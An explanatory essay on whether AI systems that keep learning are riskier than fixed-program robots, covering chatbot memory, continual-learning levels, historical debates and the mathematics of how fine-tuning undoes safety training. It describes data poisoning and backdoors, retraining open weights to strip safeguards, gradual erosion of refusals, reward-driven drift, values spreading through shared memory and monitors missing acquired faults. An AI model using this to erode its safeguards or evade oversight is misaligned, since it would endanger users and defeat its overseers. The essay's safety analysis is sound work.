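# AI systems that learn compared with fixed-program robots: whether learning adds danger, and how easily harmful behaviour can be taught

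## Fixed programs, trained models and systems that keep learning

Robots and computer programs get their behaviour in two main ways. People can write instructions for the machine to follow, or they can train it by running a learning procedure over examples and feedback until it does roughly what they want. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines machine learning as a system learning its task from "information or experimentation, rather than being programmed step by step". Some trained systems stop learning when they go into use, while others keep learning, so what they encounter in use continues to shape their behaviour.

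A warehouse robot, for example, might have to fetch boxes from shelves and bring them to a packing table without hitting anyone. It could be built in three versions with the same wheels, arm and cameras. One would run a fixed program, one would run a trained model that no longer changes, and one would keep learning while it works in the warehouse.

### Written instructions

A fixed program is a set of instructions that people write and that stay the same until someone rewrites them. In the warehouse robot, one instruction might cut power to the wheels when the laser scanner detects an object within 1.5 metres, and another might send the robot to its charger when the battery drops below 20%. An engineer had to think of each case beforehand. If nobody thought of a case, such as a ladder leaning across the aisle above the scanner's beam, the existing rules still determine what the robot does.

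A fixed program can still store information that changes. The robot's stock list changes every hour, so the robot drives to different shelves, but the rules for using the list stay the same. An engineer who wants to know why the robot stopped can look for the line of code that stopped it, and can compare a suspect copy of the program with the original. This is slow work in a large program, but the engineer can read the code.

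### Trained weights

The trained robot has a model that turns each camera image into motor commands, with no line of code about a metre and a half. The model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to compute the commands. The weights determine the model's behaviour, and training means adjusting them.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with a sentence missing its last word, "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's predictions are largely random. Training on millions of sentences gradually adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. According to OpenAI, the finished model holds only these adjusted numbers and no copies of the sentences. This is slightly overstated, since language models do reproduce some famous or boilerplate passages word for word, as the psychologist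 Zhicheng Lin notes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). But most output recombines patterns from many sources, and nobody can inspect the weights and find the line responsible for a given answer.

Robots learn from other material. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes three kinds: demonstrations establish a behaviour, corrections fill the gaps that appear in use, and rewards allow improvement where someone can check the outcome. Operators might first drive the warehouse robot by remote control for some weeks while it records what they do. When it later clips a shelf, an operator takes over, and the recording of that correction becomes a new example. The robot might then practise in simulation, gaining points for each box delivered and losing them for each collision. This last step is reinforcement learning, training that makes behaviour more likely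 when it earns a reward.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. A warehouse that handles glass bottles could fine-tune the robot on a few hundred recordings of careful bottle-handling and leave the rest of its skills roughly as they were.

Safety training is also ordinary training, aimed at making a model refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. For chatbots it often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward. This training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin rejects the idea that it puts a lid on a neutral machine. Companies also put separate filters around a model, which they can add or remove without retraining it. The robot could have both kinds of safeguard. A learned habit of slowing down near people would be stored in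 the same weights as its steering, while a bumper switch that cuts the motors would work whatever the weights were.

When training ends, the developer copies the weights to every robot in the fleet and stops adjusting them. If the robot also carries nothing over from one task to the next, it is a frozen system.

### What a chatbot keeps from a conversation

Many people think a chatbot learns from every conversation, as a person would. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China and found that this was one of four common beliefs about how chatbot memory works. One participant wondered whether memory meant labelling old chats and training the model on them. Others believed that chatbots keep nothing beyond the current chat. Eighteen interviews can't show how widespread either belief is, but the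 programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, counted the belief in constant learning among the most common misconceptions about these tools. He had heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to "train" a better bot.

Some people make the opposite mistake and take a chatbot for a fixed program. In an August 2025 poll of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, 21% thought a tool like ChatGPT follows a script of prewritten responses, and 45% thought it looks up an exact answer in a database. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) draws on the same data.

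Most chatbots' weights don't change during conversations. Each time a user sends a message, the product sends the model the conversation so far, called its context, and the model computes a reply from it. A new chat starts with a clean context. Willison cites an engineer at Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, who described one unchanging model file loaded on tens of thousands of identical servers.

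The memory features in ChatGPT and Claude work by storing text and adding it to the clean context of a new chat. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, wrote short notes during a chat, usually when the user asked it to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and compiles its own notes, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole feature around that process. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a note that a user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that the user went there in July 2026. Claude saves its notes as separate topics during the conversation, and users can read, edit or delete each one, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

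A 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, includes the remark that "every interaction starts fresh". This is true of the weights but not of a product with its memory switched on. The essay treats memory separately from changes to weights because someone can delete a harmful stored document, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

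According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user who wants to remove a fact from ChatGPT has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where it first came up, then check files and connected apps.

The popular belief has some basis, because conversations can affect the weights later, when the company trains its next model. OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it excludes business customers' data (OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*). The delay lets the company choose what goes into the training run and test the new model before anyone uses it.

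Stored text alone can change performance a good deal. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps, using tools) whose weights stayed fixed. An agent built on the model Mistral Large attempted each of 97 tasks four times. It succeeded on 6.4% of attempts without memory and about 17% with the better of two kinds of stored memory. The advantage disappeared when the researchers counted only tasks solved in all four attempts, so the memory made success more frequent but not dependable.

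### Four levels of learning in use

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems by how long an adaptation lasts and where it is stored. Suppose aisle 7 of the warehouse has a wet floor.

- Frozen: the weights are fixed and every query is independent. A worker can mention the wet floor, and the robot's next trip will be no different.
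- Learning within a session: information builds up in the context and disappears when the session ends. The robot avoids aisle 7 until someone restarts it.
- Learning through storage: the system writes to a store outside the model and reads from it later. The robot has a note about aisle 7 and still avoids it next week, perhaps long after the floor has dried.
- Learning through weights: experience in use changes the system's own parameters. After a night's update on the workers' corrections, the robot slows down on any shiny floor, in aisle 7 or anywhere else.

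A single formula covers all four. Call the system's internal state z, which may include the conversation so far, stored memories and the weights, and call the current input x. The system draws its output from

p(· | z, x)

where p is a probability distribution and the dot stands for any output the system could give. After each turn an update mechanism may revise z, using the input, the output and any feedback from the surroundings. A frozen system keeps its starting z for good, so its distribution of outputs depends on x alone. In a system that learns within a session, z grows with the conversation and then drops back. Storage and weight changes carry the new z into later sessions, and two robots that left the factory identical can drift apart because they worked in different buildings.

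A frozen chatbot can answer the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday because it samples each answer from a probability distribution. It has learned only if the distribution itself has changed.

The formula doesn't separate learning from record-keeping, though, because the fixed-program robot also has a changing state, its stock list. Systems differ in how much of their behaviour a change in state can affect. An entry in the stock list can only alter which shelf the robot drives to, whereas a note in a language model's context can work as an instruction, and an update to the weights can alter anything the model does.

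Researchers disagree about where continual learning begins. Pacchiardi and colleagues count learning within a session as its first level. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) uses a stricter definition that excludes a frozen model reasoning over temporary context, because nothing in the system persists. The stricter definition is more useful for assessing danger that outlasts a conversation. Under it, continual learning is a lasting change in a system's behaviour caused by what it encounters in use, through stored notes or changes to its weights. One-off fine-tuning doesn't count under either definition, because a person decides to retrain the model and the system isn't adapting by itself.

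In practice, it may be unclear where a robot's new habit is stored. *Physical AI* suggests clearing the context, removing the stored records and restoring the old weights, one at a time, to see which step makes the improvement disappear.

Robots that adapt in this way are so far mostly found in research. In November 2026, the NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* described work by Wang, Oumayma Bounou, Yann LeCun and Mengye Ren on a world model, the part of a robot's software that predicts what will happen next. Their method lets the model respond during planning when, for instance, the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected.

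### Who can change a system

The developer can change any system it controls, either by rewriting the program or by training and releasing new weights. Customers can also change a trained model by fine-tuning it. They often do this by sending examples to the developer's own service, in which case the developer keeps the weights and can refuse the job.

That control ends with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came with political censorship, partly in its weights and partly in filters around the official app. Lin recounts that outside groups fine-tuned the model on factual answers to the suppressed questions, or edited its weights directly, and obtained versions that answered those questions and kept most of their other abilities. Commercial firms also retrain open-weight models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer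 2.5 by training another company's model, Kimi K2.5, further on a large body of code (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*).

Someone with no access to a model can still affect what it learns. OpenAI may train on public web pages, forum posts and blogs, after filtering out material such as spam and hate speech, so anything a person posts publicly may become training data. Placing material in training data to change what a model learns is called data poisoning. The aim may be to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain cue, called the trigger, is present.

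Users usually have to wait for a model's next version before their feedback has any effect, but Cursor has shortened the wait to hours for its model Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from live use, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it, as often as every five hours. Users sent the updated model about 3% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages than the existing one. Composer is hard to place among the four levels because its weights change in response to use, but each change passes a test before release, so the process looks like a very fast series of new versions.

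Finally, a system can change itself. ChatGPT's background process already rewrites its own notes without the user asking. Self-evolving agents are AI agents that use experience to rewrite their own memory, tools, instructions or weights. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a language model that adjusts its own weights. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thought the paper might come to be seen as a major turning point, but the researchers tested the model only by giving it a broken version and having it repair the fault.

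For the warehouse robot, the possibilities come out like this:

| Who | Fixed program | Trained, then frozen | Still learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Rewrites the instructions | Trains new weights and sends them to the fleet | Also chooses what the robot learns from at work |
| Warehouse that bought it | Edits whatever settings the developer left open | Fine-tunes it on its own recordings, if the developer allows | Also edits or deletes the stored notes |
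| Holder of open weights | Has no weights to retrain | Retrains a copy and loads it on a robot | Does the same, and the copy goes on changing |
| Stranger | Has no route through data | Adds recordings to a public collection before training | Can also place signs or objects in the aisles |
| Worker who gives feedback | Waits for a programmer to act | Waits for the next round of training | Changes the notes at once and the weights at the next update |
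| The robot itself | Updates its stock list, never its rules | Keeps nothing | Writes notes, and by its actions affects what it learns from next |

Someone who breaks into the robot's computer can alter all three versions, by replacing the program, the weights or the notes.

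## The argument that learning adds a distinct danger

People build learning machines because such machines can come to do things that nobody wrote into them. The argument that learning adds a danger of its own starts from the same fact. It has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A learning system's behaviour depends on its experience, meaning the examples, feedback and events it has learned from.
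2. After release, the maker controls only part of that experience. Customers, strangers and chance supply the rest.
3. A test describes the system as it was when someone tested it.
4. So the system can come to do harm that nobody wrote and nobody tested for.
5. And anyone who controls enough of its experience can steer it there on purpose.

Suppose the warehouse robot keeps learning at work and is rewarded according to how many boxes it delivers per hour. Workers step aside when it comes close, so passing close saves a few seconds, and over some months it gradually stops slowing down near people. The inspector who saw it slow down before it entered service made no mistake, because the robot's behaviour changed afterwards. A worker with a grudge could cause the same change faster by approving every close pass and marking every cautious one as a fault.

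Both conclusions concern what can happen, and neither includes a probability. They also do not show that a learning robot is more dangerous overall than a fixed-program robot, which might hit somebody on its first day of use because of a badly written rule.

### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer in the 1840s, held that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. In reply, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, which he thought would be quicker than writing an adult mind line by line. The education would include rewards and punishments, an early outline of reinforcement learning. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

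Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Someone who uses a computer for a calculation aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing treated the teacher's ignorance as a feature of learning machines and didn't call it a danger.

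Turing also asked how a machine's rules of operation can change if they should describe how it will react whatever its history. He answered that the learning procedure stays fixed, while the rules it produces have only "an ephemeral validity". A learning robot therefore contains a fixed program too, the code that adjusts its weights. An engineer can read every line of that code without finding out how close the robot will pass to a person, because the distance depends on what has happened to the robot.

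Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought learning machines were dangerous. In a 1949 passage that Vice reprinted, he warned that each degree of independence people give such a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) gave the example of a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. The program periodically reviewed past games and adjusted how much it valued factors such as pieces and mobility, based on which had been associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

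Samuel's losses at checkers are weak evidence of danger, since he could have switched the computer off at any time. Wiener's better argument was that people may be able to understand any machine eventually, but the understanding can come after the harm, as when a driver sees a wall too late to brake. An off switch is little use to someone who doesn't yet know there is a reason to press it. Wiener compared the makers of fast machines to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they can't sense the position of their limbs.

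Wiener's illustrations mix several dangers. His bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles, though it learns nothing. His war machine learns by practising on war games, because nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a war the country did not survive. A few years later, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener gave a definition of learning that explains the difference between the two machines. A system learns if it adjusts how it turns inputs into outputs so as to do better by some criterion. It therefore adjusts to the criterion it is given, even if that criterion doesn't capture what its maker wanted.

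Samuel published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. Its central passage is quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Samuel argued there that a machine is not a genie and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported Samuel's view at greater length. Samuel had given his checkers program one routine to remember past positions and how they turned out, and another to improve its judgement of positions. The program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, using analysis he called detailed but unimaginative. He expected that programs would come to modify their own rules, and even the way they modified them, but only after a person had shown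 them how.

Samuel and Turing hardly disagree about where the behaviour comes from, since both have a human write the learning procedure. But a rule learned from a thousand games depends on those games as well as on the programmer's intentions. Samuel didn't write the positions in the games, and he couldn't have said beforehand what the program would learn from them. In a product such as the warehouse robot, other people supply the equivalent of the games, so even if all of the robot's behaviour comes from what people put in, some of it comes from people other than the programmer.

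Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of its maker. Researchers were already building devices, such as Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, that strengthened their own connections after successful responses. Samuel thought a reasonable facsimile of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Today's language models descend from the Perceptron's approach and learn by adjusting connections, so although they aren't facsimiles of a brain, Samuel's reassurance fits them less well than it fitted his checkers program. Samuel (1981) had not changed his mind, and in comments on Wiener's work he complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". Learning can still add danger when the failing is human, as when a robot learns to crowd people because a manager rewarded speed.

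### Which changes keep a proof valid

Engineers can sometimes prove that a small system will follow a rule in every possible run, which gives more assurance than testing. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory asked whether such a proof still holds after the system learns. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being. Gordon considered that law too general to check and used narrower ones, such as never deleting a user's file.

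Gordon's running example is a mission to another planet. One rover collects samples, a second rover carries them, and a lander receives them and transmits data to Earth. Each machine follows a plan with a few states, a list of the actions it may take in each state, and conditions for moving to the next. One rule forbids the carrier to deliver while the lander is transmitting, because the lander would be taking in new data while sending old. A program called a model checker searches every combination of states the machines can reach and confirms that the original plans obey the rule.

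At one point in the plans, the carrier is picking up samples and the lander is transmitting. Then, at the same time, the carrier enters its delivering state, where it may only deliver, and the lander enters its receiving state, where it may not transmit. L(old) is the set of action sequences the plans allowed when the checker ran, and L(new) is the set they allow after the lander has learned.

- The transmitter breaks, and the lander drops "transmit" from its plan. Now L(new) ⊆ L(old): every sequence still possible was possible before, and all of those obeyed the rule. The proof stays valid, and it would for any other rule too.
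- The lander learns that it may also transmit from its receiving state. Now L(old) ⊆ L(new), and the checker never saw the extra sequences. In one of them the carrier delivers while the lander transmits, which breaks the rule.
- The lander learns to stay in its transmitting state where it used to switch to receiving. It has gained no new action. But the carrier still switches to delivering, so on the next step it can deliver while the lander transmits, and the rule breaks again.

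The last change would have been harmless if the machines had shared one joint plan, because staying put would have held the carrier back too. Even then, it could have broken a different kind of rule, one that requires something to happen eventually. In Gordon's example, the lander must receive at some point after the first rover has delivered. If the machines stay where they are, they can wait forever without doing anything forbidden, and the lander may never receive.

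| What the agent learns | "Never" rule, one joint plan | "Eventually" rule, one joint plan | Either rule, separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| To drop an action, or take a step under fewer conditions | Proof holds | Proof holds | Proof holds |
| To add an action, or take a step under more conditions | New check | New check | New check |
| To stay put or take another existing step in place of the old one | Proof holds | New check | New check |
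| To take a newly added step to another state in place of the old one | New check | New check | New check |

Rechecking agents after they learn can be slow. With three agents of 45 states each, a full check of an "eventually" rule took about 48 minutes on Gordon's workstation. A shortcut that checked only what had changed took six millionths of a second. It never passed a change that broke the rule, but half its verdicts at that size were rejections of safe changes.

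Gordon's results make the third premise more exact. A proof stops being valid when a change makes new behaviour possible, and some learning doesn't do that. A programmer's edit to a fixed program can also invalidate a proof, and earlier research on quick re-checking dealt with these edits. But a learning agent edits itself while it is working, so somebody has to arrange for the checks to happen then too.

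These guarantees don't carry over to a language model or to a robot that runs on learned weights. Gordon's agents made one small change of a known type at a time, to a plan that a computer could search completely. An update to a large model's weights changes a vast number of values at once, and nobody can tell from those values whether the update has added behaviours or only removed some.

### Testing paths instead of snapshots

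Developers of large models therefore rely on tests, mostly of the version they are about to release. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that this can't work for systems that learn in use. Monitoring after release doesn't solve this, because developers tune their monitors on that same version. A monitor might keep raising alarms about inputs the system has since learned to handle, and miss faults it has acquired. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a keynote at a 2025 research conference, extends the point to safety training, much of which also assumes a single unchanging model.

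One remedy would be to repeat the tests after every update. This suits a machine that learns a few well-defined tasks. But a general-purpose assistant that learns separately from each of a million users becomes a million different systems, too many to retest after every update.

Pacchiardi and colleagues instead propose testing how a system changes as it learns. Evaluators would build a sandbox in which copies of the system go through long stretches of simulated use. In some runs the inputs would be scripted, in others simulated users would react to what the system does, and in others the system would choose its own next step. At intervals the evaluators would switch learning off, run ordinary tests, and record what the system could do and what it tended to do. For the warehouse robot, fifty copies might work through a simulated year with careful crews, hurried crews and one saboteur, and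 be tested every simulated week. The evaluators would then use these records to train a monitor that forecasts how a robot in a real warehouse will change.

The sandbox would have to cover both accidents and attacks, as in these two hypothetical cases. A medical assistant that learns from sympathetic conversations might get worse at reasoning about patients' privacy without anyone intending it. An attacker might use a long series of innocent-looking chemistry lessons to gradually weaken a model's refusals.

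Two features of complicated systems could make the plan fail. Tiny differences may grow until forecasting fails, as they do in weather. Behaviour may also settle into one of several stable patterns, and every simulated run may happen to reach a harmless one. Simulation therefore can't prove the system safe, however many runs end well, although a single harmful run would show that it can go wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues infer these obstacles from the mathematics of changing systems and leave the question of how common they are to experiment. The sandbox is still a proposal, and the nearest working example they cite is a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts within a single session.

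*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay from a 2026 series on language-model agents that learn, adds that safety work loses its "last-mover advantage". At present a developer can finish with safety training, test the result and release it, and no later training overwrites that work. If the system learns on the job, that learning comes after the safety training and could overwrite it. The essay describes three ways a system's values might then change.

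The simplest route requires only ordinary training on work that rewards bad habits. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their hours, and people who sell for a living often get better at manipulation. A developer can remove training tasks that teach such things before release, but it doesn't choose the jobs customers later give the system.

Reflection might also change a system's values. A system trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will face cases where these values conflict, and might respond by ranking one above the others. If it has lasting memory, it can carry that conclusion into every later session. The essay uses Richard Ngo's term "value systematization" for merging several values into a simpler, broader one, as some people do when they become utilitarians. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems would reflect on their goals at all, and the essay acknowledges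 that several other researchers disagree with it.

Lastly, values might spread between copies of a system through notes in a shared memory. A copy that has come to value influence over later copies has a reason to write notes that influence them, so such notes would tend to multiply.

Two existing safeguards also weaken when developers no longer make the final changes to a system. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, but a system that learns in use could read it later. An attacker could also supply it one piece at a time, which is harder to catch than a complete fine-tuning dataset that passes through a filter all at once. Pre-release tests become less informative too, because a laboratory can't easily imitate months of memories in which each event led to the next.

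### Objections and replies

Fixed programs can be dangerous too. A malicious programmer can write one that drives a robot into people, and an intruder can swap good code for bad. The argument against learning is only that it adds another way for a robot to become harmful. Someone has to alter a well-behaved fixed program to make it harmful, and comparing it with the original will show the alteration. A learning robot can become harmful through the inputs it receives in a normal day's work, with no intruder. Comparing it with the original shows only that it has changed, which a learning robot is meant to do.

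A more serious objection is that learning also lets machines improve. A fixed-program robot that doesn't respond to a ladder leaning across the aisle will do the same tomorrow, while a learning robot might need only one correction. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists quicker correction as a benefit of learning in use, along with memories that people can read to see what a system has learned. Honest corrections might far outnumber harmful ones and leave the learning robot safer on balance, and the argument doesn't rule this out. It does imply that a saboteur can teach the robot through the same channel as a foreman, and that a machine able to unlearn bad habits can also unlearn good ones. Turing noted that learned processes never give complete certainty, since "if they did they could not be unlearnt". How well the objection holds for a given product depends largely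 on who may give corrections and who checks them.

Engineers could also restrict the learning so that the system never moves far from the version they tested. The warehouse robot, for example, might learn which aisles to avoid but never how close to pass to a person. Engineers could also store what the system learns as text, so that people can read it, and save earlier versions, so that changes can be undone. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest capping how much experience a system may accumulate, and pausing or rolling back its learning when forecasts become unreliable. Cursor applies the same idea by testing each update to its coding model before release. Gordon's first result covers the extreme case, in which an agent may only drop actions. Every proof about the agent still holds, but it never learns to do anything new.

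This is the best of the objections, and the 2026 essay largely accepts it. The essay argues that all the risks it describes are much worse when learning is unbounded and unreadable. The remaining problems are mostly practical. Rolling back helps only after someone has noticed a problem. An agent with readable memories could pass on everything it has learned by copying a few files. The hardest work, such as medical research, may need changes to the weights, and if unrestricted learners turn out to be much more capable, companies will feel pressure to sell them.

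Finally, the argument's second premise fails for a truly frozen system, because nothing that happens after release changes the system, so its test results don't go out of date. Part of the argument applies again if the system has a memory feature or if someone obtains the weights and trains them further.

### Drift, retraining and surprise

People say of very different events that an AI "learned" to do harm. Three dangers in particular need separate evidence and separate remedies.

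Drift is unintended change in a system's behaviour caused by ordinary use. It requires a system that learns while it works, so a frozen system cannot drift. For example, a robot has drifted if it gradually stops slowing down for people. The natural defences are to limit updates and test the system repeatedly.

Misuse by a retrainer occurs when someone deliberately trains a model further until it does what its maker tried to prevent. Even if the maker froze the original model's weights and tested it well, those tests don't cover the retrained weights. Defences include keeping the weights secret, screening the examples that customers submit for fine-tuning, and tamper resistance, which is how well a model's safeguards survive training meant to remove them. Someone with a fixed program's source code can also rewrite it to cause harm, but they have to work out the harmful behaviour and code it,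 whereas a retrainer may only have to supply examples of it.

A system that hasn't changed since it was tested can still surprise people when it meets an input that nobody tried. The test was then incomplete rather than out of date. Trained models are prone to this because no one wrote their rules, but a fixed program can also be unpredictable. Turing wrote a small one for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply by studying the earlier ones.

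After an accident, an investigator with saved copies of the robot's software can start to work out whether the fault was there at release, was learned by accident, or was taught on purpose. The investigator first loads the factory version and presents it with the same situation many times, since its outputs may vary. If it does the same harmful thing about as often as the version involved in the accident, the fault was there at release and later learning doesn't explain it. If it doesn't, something changed the robot after release, and the record of what it learned from, if anyone kept one, may show whether a person intended the change.

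## Why a training algorithm learns harm as readily as help

Training adjusts a model's weights by the same calculation whether the examples show it refusing harmful requests or complying with them, and the weights don't record what the trainers intended.

### The loss and one training step

A model's loss on an example measures how badly it predicts that example. For language models, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the example's answer. The loss is 0 if the model was certain of the answer, and about 3 if it gave the answer a probability of one in twenty.

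Take a model with a single weight, w, and a single decision, whether to refuse a harmful request. It refuses with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

The model refuses half the time at w = 0 and more often as w increases. Suppose safety training has left w at 3, so that p, the probability of refusal, is about 95%.

Someone now trains it on a harmful request labelled "comply". The model gave that answer a probability of 1 − p, so the loss is −ln(1 − p). The algorithm computes the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss rises as w rises. Here the slope is exactly p. One step of gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weight against the slope:

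new w = w − (step size) × p

With a step size of 1, the first example takes w from 3 to 2.05. Further "comply" examples continue the fall:

| "Comply" examples so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 3.00 | 2.05 | 1.16 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.65 | −1.83 |
| Chance of refusing | 95% | 89% | 76% | 60% | 45% | 34% | 14% |

An example labelled "refuse" has the loss −ln p, and its step raises w by 1 − p. One rule covers both labels if y is 1 for "refuse" and 0 for "comply":

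new w = w + (step size) × (y − p)

The training rule moves the weight by the gap between the label and the model's prediction, and it has no term for harm. If the model starts at w = −3 and gets ten "refuse" examples, its refusals rise from 5% to 86%, the mirror image of the table.

Surprising examples also change the model more than expected ones. The first "comply" example moves w by 0.95 and the tenth by only 0.16. Undoing those ten examples would take 24 "refuse" examples, because the model would already tend to refuse by the time it reached most of them.

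If the labels are mixed and a share s of them are "refuse", the average move is s(1 − p) − (1 − s)p, which simplifies to s − p. The average move is zero when p = s, so a model trained on examples that are 90% refusals settles at refusing about 90% of the time.

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derive the same rule for a full language model. At each token, the correction is the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the example's. Reinforcement learning replaces the label with a reward, but a person still has to choose what to reward.

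### What the one-weight model leaves out

In a large model each weight affects many skills, so training in one subject can change behaviour in another. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's open-weight model Llama-2-7B safety training, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 harmless maths problems. Its attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that an automatic judge found it had answered unsafely, was then 66%. When the fine-tuning used 5,000 film-review sentences instead, the rate was only 6%. The one-weight model can't show this effect, because a maths problem has neither label and so can't change w.

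When harmful examples made up a tenth of the maths set, the rate rose to 77%. The mixed-label rule would predict 10% only if the other nine tenths had been refusals, but they were maths problems, which do nothing to preserve refusals.

The one-weight model also treats every request alike and makes only one decision, whereas a language model writes hundreds of tokens. At w = 3, it behaves the same whether it got there through 24 examples or a billion. Explanations of why safety training is so easy to undo each start from a feature this model lacks.

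### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced the weakness to the way replies begin. The safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B opened 96% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of them. When the researchers forced its replies to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2%, because the model had already learned from ordinary text how such a sentence continues.

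Safety training can therefore prevent harmful answers mostly by changing a model's predictions for the first few tokens. A comparison of a model before and after safety training showed that it had done so, since the two versions' predictions on harmful answers differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Fine-tuning on harmful examples reverses the safety training at the same tokens. A safety-trained model gives the first tokens of these examples the lowest probability, so the corrections there are largest. Six training steps on 100 such examples raised the share of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88%.

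The gap between label and prediction also explains why safety training mainly changes the start of a reply. Once a reply has begun with a refusal, the model predicts the rest fairly well even without safety training, so there is little left to correct. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this. If the model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions there is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). For ε = 0.01, that is about a seventh of the constant. In real text, however, even a probability of one half is high for a single exact token, and at that level the bound guarantees no reduction. The theorem makes the tendency plausible but doesn't show how strong it is in practice.

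*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds another cause, which is that a reply's first tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that produce them receive corrections from all of it.

Developers can train safety more deeply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training with examples presented in stages suppressed unsafe replies about three times as strongly, and that most of the gain persisted 20 to 100 tokens into the reply.

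### The pull of the larger dataset

A second explanation concerns pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to spring back towards it, and they call this elasticity. They compare the model to two springs joined end to end, one stiff and one soft. Any pull stretches the soft spring more. In a model, the size of a dataset acts as the stiffness:

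(size of dataset) × (loss of fit to that dataset) = the same for both datasets

If the pre-training data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, a little new training should worsen the model's fit to the safety data 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data.

The theorem concerns a model fitted to all the data together, so it doesn't depend on the order of learning. People often summarise it as models returning to what they learned first. Order and size are easy to confuse here because pre-training usually comes first and is also far larger. The proof also assumes a particular statistical shape for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

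They tested elasticity in two ways. In one experiment, they saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later snapshots on answers from earlier ones, and earlier snapshots on answers from later ones. Training later snapshots on earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). In the other experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

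A fast fall that levels off is weak evidence for a pull towards pre-training, because the one-weight model, which had no pre-training, shows it too. The switch in order at the end is better evidence, because in the one-weight model a version that starts out refusing more still refuses more at every step.

### Overwritten or disconnected

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, because the new training changes weights the old skill depended on. Alssum and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to this effect, known as catastrophic forgetting. They added stored safety examples, equal to 5% of the maths data, to the maths training and trained the model to reproduce its earlier outputs on them. The attack success rate was 0.5% instead of 66%, while maths accuracy fell from 25% to 22%.

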